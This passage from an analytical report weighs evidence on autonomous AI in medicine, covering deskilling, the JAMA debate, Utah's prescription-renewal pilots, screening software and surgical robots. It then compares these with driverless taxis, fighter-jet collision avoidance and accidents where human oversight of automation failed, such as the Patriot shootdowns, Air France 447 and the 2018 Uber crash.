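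A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after study cannot rule out several other explanations. The two periods covered different seasons, and other things at the centres may have changed. The patients may also have differed. If doctors began to use the software on the patients they were most worried about, those left for unassisted colonoscopy would have had fewer adenomas. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for the differences they had recorded.

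Following, over the same six months, similar centres that did not get the software would help. If their detection rates also fell, AI probably did not cause the decline. Randomly choosing when each centre gets the software would be better still.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability, since three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for years. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out, and a reminder might fix that more easily than retraining. Either way, patients are worse off when these doctors work without the software.

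The trade would be easier to accept if the software reliably found more adenomas. Randomized trials suggested that it does, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that more recent studies in everyday practice have raised doubts about the benefit.

### The case for AI alone

Deskilling is one of several reasons to doubt that doctors will remain useful supervisors of AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) combines these reasons into the strongest recent case against the centaur model in medicine. Emanuel and colleagues name five tasks in which AI already rivals or beats doctors: drawing out the relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They argue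 that in such tasks AI alone is likely to give better care than either a doctor or a doctor with AI. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030.

The claim about human-AI pairs is based on the analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and the review of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues. Emanuel explained the logic to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic supports him in this case, because a doctor who caught half of the AI's errors would still do net harm if she overturned more than about 1 in 2,000 of its correct decisions.

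However, the AI systems in their evidence were far below 99.9%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the studies. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in simulated consultations, Google's AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care doctors.

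An AI that is wrong in 40% of cases makes many errors that a reviewing doctor could correct. If she fixed a quarter of them, she would raise overall accuracy as long as she overturned fewer than one in six of the AI's correct answers. But she may not be able to fix a quarter, since doctors like her solve so few of these cases unaided. Today's models are better than o3, which makes her review harder to justify.

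Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge serious caveats. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. A few recent studies found that doctors matched or beat AI, for example on cases with unusual features, and language models can still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures will need people for now. They also make an exception for radiology, where they think humans and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The MASAI results are therefore consistent with their argument but do little to test it.

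Their choice of evidence is more open to criticism. According to epocrates, they dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on GPT-4's 2023 result of 92% on written cases. This is partly defensible, since a newer model can probably do whatever an older one did, while an older model's failure may no longer matter. But applying that rule means counting nearly every old success and almost no old failure, so the evidence is better suited to showing what the best models can do than to estimating how often they beat doctors.

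### Who stands to gain

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Curai treats patients with AI but keeps a team of doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases. Rules that let AI do more of this work without doctors would presumably lower Curai's costs.

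Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, is a less obvious advocate. According to TecnoAndroid, he had dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions about AI for years but began to reconsider after reading a book by Robert Wachter, who became the article's best-known critic. Emanuel then brought in Khosla, who proposed adding his son.

In *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics*, Sharma wonders whether this is the strongest possible conflict of interest. Prasad, a doctor who has often criticized such conflicts, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. That is a poor defence of the practice, but he is right that an argument can be sound whoever makes it. Other people did the analysis of 106 experiments, so the authors' interests matter most where they used their own judgment, such as in deciding which studies to set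 aside.

In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla asks only for a willingness to experiment with putting AI in control, which is easier to defend than a forecast that AI will prevail. He discloses his stake in a company where doctors supervise AI and allows that such supervision may be a perfectly good way to practise medicine.

### Better process and better outcomes

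Most of the replies appeared in newsletters, interviews and online posts. In a short one, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points out that hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure, such as whether doctors follow a guideline, and have often found that patients did no better. Most studies in which AI beats doctors measure things of this kind. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but treatment failure did not fall.

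Emanuel and colleagues could answer that the Kenyan trial tested the arrangement they criticize. The AI's advice was usually good, and the people in charge often failed to act on it. An AI that prescribed by itself would not have had that problem. But nobody has shown that it would have cured more patients, and in a clinic where 98% of patients do fine, it could hardly have cured many more. It would also have carried out the 4% of its advice that the panel thought unsafe or inappropriate. The Kenyan trial gives reason not to assume that better answers mean healthier patients, whether the AI works alone or with a doctor.

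The insulin trial is the best reply to Ranji, because reaching the right dose sooner matters to a patient with diabetes. Diabetes is also a chronic disease, and managing chronic disease is one of the five tasks. But the trial had only 32 patients, so it justifies a bigger trial more than a change in practice.

### Who establishes the facts

Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, criticizes the JAMA argument but accepts part of it. He agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a tidy set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. He had argued in his book that doctors working with AI would provide the best care, and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". One of his reasons is that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a doctor has to draw those facts out.

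He cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues in which chatbots diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case than when given the full written version. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One participant reduced "the worst headache of my life" to a bad headache, which a person in that much pain would be unlikely to do. The objection is fair, but it also weakens the evidence Emanuel and Baker-Butler favour most, since AMIE's patients were actors who had no symptoms either.

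Their better evidence is Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient, and the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The AI collected its own facts, so the result can't be due to an expert having organized the case first. However, Ranji's objection still applies, because the study compared only recommendations.

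A reader's comment published with Prasad's reply takes Wachter's point about facts further. In a written case, someone has already checked the facts, so a doctor reviewing the AI's answer can correct only its reasoning. Real records contain mistakes that people copy from one note to the next, and the commenter describes a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. The commenter also cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in each case, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

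If this is right, experiments with written cases underestimate doctors who question and examine the patient. This does not apply to doctors who only sign orders, because they see the same faulty record as the software. The advantage of examining the patient may not last, since Wachter expects AI to learn eventually to make sense of messy real cases.

### What else a doctor does

Wachter also argues that, whether or not AI is more accurate, doctors do things that nobody will notice until they are gone, such as breaking bad news and guiding a patient towards the choice that suits her. He compares them to doormen, whom people once expected automatic doors to replace. Luxury buildings still employ doormen because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints.

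Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman never killed anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but it doesn't show that AI alone would make fewer errors on the same patients. Emanuel also told Southwick that nobody has a good estimate of how often doctors misdiagnose.

Prasad has a sharper answer to the doorman argument. He guesses that an oncologist spends perhaps 5% of the week on long talks about the end of life, and a nurse or general doctor could lead many of those talks. Patients may need a person with them without needing that person to control the treatment. For example, a hospital could let AI choose the antibiotic and still have a doctor sit with the family.

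*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports on an October 2026 article in Annals of Internal Medicine in which Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors should keep the treatment decision itself. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they say that somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result, and that AI can't do this however accurate it becomes. No trial could refute a claim about who should be responsible, but one could show whether patients do worse when a doctor has the last word.

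### A trial with all three groups

None of these trials compared a doctor alone, AI alone and the two together, so nobody has yet settled the main question with evidence from patients' outcomes. The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, said the JAMA argument "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care, and blames the shortage of studies on a lack of rules for approval, liability and payment. He and Wachter have since signed a joint proposal for licensing autonomous systems, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*.

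Such a trial would have to be large. If treatments fail in 2% of patients, as in Kenya, showing that one arrangement cuts this to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if the researchers assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. The doctors who work with AI should also spend some days without it, so that the researchers can check for deskilling, a decline in the doctors' own skills.

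Insulin dosing would be a sensible place to start trials of AI alone. Patients can measure their own blood sugar, the software can have a firm maximum dose, and a doctor can step in before several small mistakes add up to a dangerous one. A similar trial for sepsis would be much harder to justify, because a patient given the wrong drug on the first night may die before anyone can correct it.

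## Safety records of systems that already decide alone

Some machines already make high-consequence decisions that nobody approves case by case, though trials with patients haven't settled whether AI alone is safer than AI with a doctor. In medicine, they screen eyes for disease and clear normal X-rays. Driverless taxis carry passengers through several US cities, and a flight computer takes over from fighter pilots who are about to hit the ground. How much these systems' safety records prove depends on which cases the systems handle, who counted the errors and how much help people still give them.

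### Retinal screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness with few early symptoms, so patients need regular eye exams, which many skip. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a doctor also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, the software gives no result, and staff retake them or refer the patient anyway. The system is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinal damage, and it does not screen for other eye diseases.

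In the trial behind the authorization, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 patients at ten US primary care sites. It detected 87% of the patients with more than mild damage, missing about one in eight of them, and correctly cleared 91% of the others. That miss rate would be alarming for sepsis, but retinal damage usually progresses slowly, and a patient who follows the advice gets another test a year later. The software would miss the same patient twice less than 2% of the time if the two results were independent, but the actual rate is probably higher because damage that is hard to see one year may still be hard to see the next.

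The clearest benefit so far is that more people get tested. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. As with the insulin assistant, the AI's advantage was availability. But only about two-thirds of the patients the AI referred went on to see a specialist.

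### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received clearance for the European market in 2022. Decisions are delegated to it case by case. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it is highly confident that the image is normal, and leaves all the others to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the software on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with specialist radiologists' judgments. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays. The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72% of them, perhaps partly because radiologists leave out old or harmless findings.

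Despite its 99.1% sensitivity, the software would have been wrong in about 1 in 13 of its automatic reports. It would have reported 130 X-rays by itself, and 10 of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. The error rate was this high because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray, while the software was so cautious that it cleared only 28% of the normal ones. If only 10% of patients had an abnormality, the same software would be wrong in roughly 1 in 280 automatic reports. To judge the safety of such a system, a hospital therefore needs to know how many of its own patients have abnormal X-rays as well as the system's sensitivity.

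### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system called Doctronic for $4. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The company's list has about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injectables.

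The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent blood tests. It passes the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case falls outside its guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist who receives the order can also ask for a doctor.

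The agreement reduces human review in stages. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes out. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Other accounts describe the stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (2026) puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean far more checking before the AI works alone.

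Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months:

| AI's decision | Share of cases | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first reviewer agreed in 91% of cases, and at least one of two reviewers agreed in 97% |
| Don't renew | 28% | Reviewers agreed in 69% of cases and thought the AI too cautious in 31% |

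The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first wanted more information, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also all Doctronic's own physicians. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the original plan for lacking an independent evaluation, which the state has since begun. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. Comparing those two rates is fairer than expecting perfect agreement, though two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

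Officials welcomed the AI's caution, but Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the system approved every request on which reviewers found it too cautious, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. About one in nine approvals would then be for requests that the current software refuses, and the 91% figure does not measure how well the retuned software would handle borderline cases.

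The pilot has also been less autonomous than its publicity suggested. Fierce Healthcare reported that after seven months a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the agreement only after it was made, asked for its suspension in April. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every decision. This was a reasonable defence, but it also means the results up to then came from a system with a human in the loop.

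No serious harm from Doctronic's AI had come to light after about three months, according to the status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate in cases where its AI and its doctors disagreed. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefit.

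The numbers are also small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company figures of 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Becker's Hospital Review reports, but these results come nowhere near supporting that claim.

Utah has since allowed an app to write new prescriptions, which Doctronic may not do. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app, from Nolla Health, is limited to eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the AI sends them, and checks the next 400 patients' weekly, after they are sent. After that, the physician checks at least 10% once a month. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious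 error among them, a 10% sample would catch such an error about once every ten months. That may be acceptable for creams whose most likely side effect is dry skin, but not for heart drugs.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots are much less independent than their name suggests. Lee and colleagues counted 49 that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 and found none above Level 3.

| Level | Robots | With clinical testing data | Example |
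|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the surgeon keeps continuous control | 42 | 13 | Arms that copy the surgeon's hand movements |
| 2: the robot carries out a set task | 4 | 3 | A water jet that removes prostate tissue along a planned path |
| 3: the robot also proposes a plan for the patient | 3 | 3 | A needle guide that suggests where to take a prostate biopsy |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | – |

Lee and colleagues note that at Levels 2 and 3 the surgeon still reviews the robot's plan or chooses its actions, so none of the 49 robots decides alone. Only 19 came with clinical testing data. The FDA cleared 44 of the 49 through a procedure in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without testing it on patients. Lee and colleagues warn that a series of small changes could eventually produce a far more complex robot that nobody has tested clinically.

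Experimental robots can do more. In 2025, Kim and colleagues described one that had learned from videos of surgeons to clip and cut the duct and artery, a central part of gallbladder removal. It succeeded without human help on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on. But the organs weren't in living animals, so they didn't bleed or move with each breath.

Stroke treatment may be a better place to start automating than whole operations. Surgeons can treat many strokes by threading a catheter through the arteries to the brain and pulling out the clot, but patients far from a large hospital often lose valuable time in transit. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating only the hardest step, steering through the arteries. Local staff would insert the catheter, which is easy to learn, and a distant specialist would approve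 the robot's plan and supervise. Most automation in medicine begins with the easy cases, but this proposal begins with the hard step because small hospitals have nobody who can perform it. For now, catheter robots mostly let a surgeon steer from a distance. They add cost and time, and haven't clearly improved patients' outcomes.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* that full autonomy is rarely realistic where patients and procedures vary so much. They expect robots to take over limited subtasks under supervision.

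### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a much longer record. The largest US operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Its cars drive only in areas it has mapped in detail, and they slow down, stop or pull over when they can't continue safely.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis, up to January 2025, with an estimate for human drivers. They based the estimate on police crash reports and mileage data for the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drove most. They left out freeways, where the taxis carried few passengers at the time. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent for the taxis (confidence interval 39% to 99%), and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent.

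Company authorship is a reason for care, but Waymo would find it hard to hide a serious crash because federal rules require it to report them. The comparison group is more open to doubt because it includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern brakes. The results therefore show whether the taxis are safer than the traffic they replace, not whether they are safer than a sober, careful driver in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re came closer to that second comparison in a 2024 study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 90% lower than for human drivers of recent car models with safety features.

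The taxis also get some human help. When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, such as a confusing lane closure, it can ask a remote worker, who answers while the car continues to do the driving. The chief executive of Cruise, a former rival, wrote in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2–4% of the time. Crash rates therefore measure the cars and their remote staff together, so we can't tell from them how many crashes there would have been if nobody had answered.

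### The rule of three

Deaths are rare enough that even tens of millions of miles can't prove much about them. Suppose that human drivers kill someone at a rate of p per mile. If a driverless system were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about

e^(−pn)

To rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%. This requires pn to be at least ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the system needs

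n = 3/p

miles without a death. Statisticians call this the rule of three. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the system needs 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million miles. Waymo had driven about half that distance without a human at the wheel by September 2025.

The 250-million-mile test assumes no deaths, and a single death raises the required distance to about 395 million miles. A death counts even if somebody else caused it, as when a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A system twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death, so failing the test wouldn't show that it was dangerous. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so Kusano and colleagues could find a difference in them much sooner.

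By the same rule, showing that a program causes a certain fatal harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients takes 30,000 patients without a case. At the pace of its first nine months, Utah's pilot would need almost ten years to receive that many requests. Even if none of its nearly 600 completed renewals caused serious harm, that would rule out only a rate above about 1 in 200. The eight pig gallbladders are too few for this rule, but by the exact calculation, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

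Medicine also has problems that the formula leaves out. Police nearly always learn of a road death. But if an AI renews a blood pressure drug that a patient should have stopped, and she faints and breaks her hip two months later, her doctors may never connect the two. Zero reported harms therefore means little unless somebody has followed up every patient. Software updates also complicate the count, because miles or patients from an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. And for many medical harms, nobody knows p, the human rate that the AI would have to beat.

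### The computer that takes over from fighter pilots

Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of the ground while chasing a target. Flying a working aircraft into the ground has caused about three-quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to prevent such crashes.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment at which it can still avoid a crash. If the pilot has not reacted by then, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and hands back control. It waits this long because pilots fly low on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. Pilots can also override it, unless they have blacked out.

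The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. There was no control group, but one matters less here than for most medical results. When a recording shows an unconscious pilot diving at the ground and the computer pulling up seconds before impact, there is little doubt about what would have happened otherwise. It is never this clear that a sepsis program saved a patient. However, the count comes from the system's owner and doesn't include the flying hours needed to calculate a rate.

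In this arrangement, the person acts and the machine steps in only when the person has almost certainly failed. Most proposals for human oversight reverse these roles, with a person catching the machine's errors. Hospitals could copy this arrangement, for example by letting doctors prescribe as usual and having software block only the orders that would almost certainly kill the patient.

### Narrow tasks and safe fallbacks

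Most of these systems do one narrow job in a defined setting and have a safe default for uncertain cases. The eye software refers the patient, ChestLink leaves the X-ray to a radiologist, and the flight computer does nothing until a crash is seconds away.

Driverless taxis don't fit the first part of this pattern. Waymo's record is among the strongest, even though city driving is a broad task that involves cyclists, roadworks and people who step out from behind buses. A limited area and the ability to stop seem to matter more than the simplicity of the task.

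Software with a narrow job can still be dangerous. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight software whose only task was to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. It relied on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. The F-16's computer intervenes for only a few seconds before returning control to the pilot, so a single mistake has less time to do harm.

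Fallbacks can fail too. In 2023 a Cruise taxi that had hit a pedestrian followed its rule to pull over and dragged her along the road. A fallback can also be safe but inconvenient. When Google tested its eye-screening software in Thai clinics, Beede and colleagues (2020) found that it rejected 21% of the images, often because of poor lighting. Some patients whose eyes may have been healthy then had to travel to a specialist.

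Limiting a system to easy cases makes it safer, but also makes its record look better than that of people who handle harder ones. Suppose doctors make errors in 0.5% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones, and a hospital gives all the easy cases to a program that is exactly as good as they are. The program's error rate will be 0.5% and the doctors' will be 5%, so the program will look ten times safer. A fair comparison needs doctors' results on the same easy cases. Once the program handles those cases, the hospital could still collect such results by sending a random few to doctors without telling them what the program had decided.

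Many urgent decisions have no safe fallback. A driverless taxi can stop, and an eye patient can wait a week for a specialist, but when a program's sepsis result is uncertain, delay may kill the patient. The program can only call a doctor, which helps if one is free.

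## Accidents in which human control failed or was missing

When software can't handle a case, it usually hands it to a person. This is safe only if the person can work out what has gone wrong and act in time. Accident investigations give the most detailed evidence of what happens when people can't, because flight recorders and computer logs often preserve the last minutes second by second.

### The ironies of automation

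Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why these handovers so often go badly. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, including emergencies, the hardest part of the job. The machine also takes over the routine work that used to keep operators in practice. They may therefore be beginners again by the time they have to step in, when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

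An operator who takes over from a machine also doesn't know what has just been happening. Bainbridge, a psychologist, noted that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to act before she understands the situation. The takeover problem is this missing context combined with lost skill.

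Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

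Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise stepping in.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot, so she is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless she stops it, so she is on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

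The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March. As the aircraft began to descend, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply.

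The crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had no codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the US, so the crew couldn't monitor the wider airspace. The software's criteria were very broad and covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them.

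It isn't clear whether this crew was in the loop or on the loop. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that this way of operating suited heavy missile attacks and not the war the crews were fighting. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only 1 friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as true ones. The automation did its main job well, since none of the nine missiles caused damage.

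After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a human check before each shot. They left the software in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone ordered it to ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself. One launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18 that happened to be nearby.

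*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case and that the Army disciplined nobody. After the F-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley objects that the board judged in hindsight and that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The dead F-18 pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004) that he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

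The Air Force then took over the decision on every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before the Air Force can decide, so in Hawley's view the change removed Patriot from combat. The Army later taught operators to question the software's classifications, but it didn't make their training much longer. In 2017 Hawley, who had warned the Army about most of these problems in 1992, reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

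### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, with two copilots supervising it (on the loop) while the captain rested. Ice probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots had to fly by hand, at night, in turbulence, with unreliable speed readings. All 228 people on board died. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers found on the ocean floor two years later.

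| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The speed on the left-hand display drops from about 275 knots to 60. One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 0:46 | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot keeps pulling the nose up |
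| 1:37 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2:12 | The pilot lowers the nose. The readings return, and so does the stall warning |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. This crew never recognized the stall. The stall warning probably made it harder to recognize, because it depended on valid speed readings. It stopped when the stall became so deep that the system rejected the readings, and it returned when the pilot lowered the nose. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but this one failed in a way that was hard to notice.

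The copilots were experienced, and one had flown more than 6,500 hours. But in the previous six months he had flown 204 hours and made only 9 landings and 11 take-offs. Airline pilots do most of their hand flying during take-off and landing, and watching an autopilot at cruising height is poor practice for flying by hand at that height.

The BEA listed the pilots' control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall among the causes. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but in May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the appeals court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and gave each the maximum fine, 225,000 euros. The judge stressed the chain of causes leading to the pilots' actions. According to the Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving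 father says justice still missing* (2026), the case against Air France was about training for iced sensors, and the case against Airbus was partly about how urgently it had warned airlines. Both companies said they would appeal.

The automation had switched off in the Air France cockpit, but the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 wrongly believed theirs was still on. As their Boeing 777 approached San Francisco in July 2013, the pilot flying unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft slowed and sank too low. It passed through the correct path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute. Another pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet, about 20 seconds later at that rate. The aircraft hit a seawall, and 3 of the 291 passengers died, according to *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and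 Impact With Seawall* (2014), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The displays showed the airspeed throughout, but the crew failed to monitor it. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew, but it also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately explained how the throttle and autopilot systems worked together.

### The Uber test car, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver at the wheel was on the loop, meaning that she could take over at any moment, and Uber relied on her to do so whenever the software failed.

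The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. Each new label reset the record of her movement, so the software couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still, and with 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had disabled the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, as *Blind Spot* recounts, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the computer was driving. The driver got an alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

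Nobody could have responded to that alert, so it was useless for handing control to the driver. She could have seen Herzberg without it, but she was watching a video on her phone. At 40 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in just under 3 seconds without braking.

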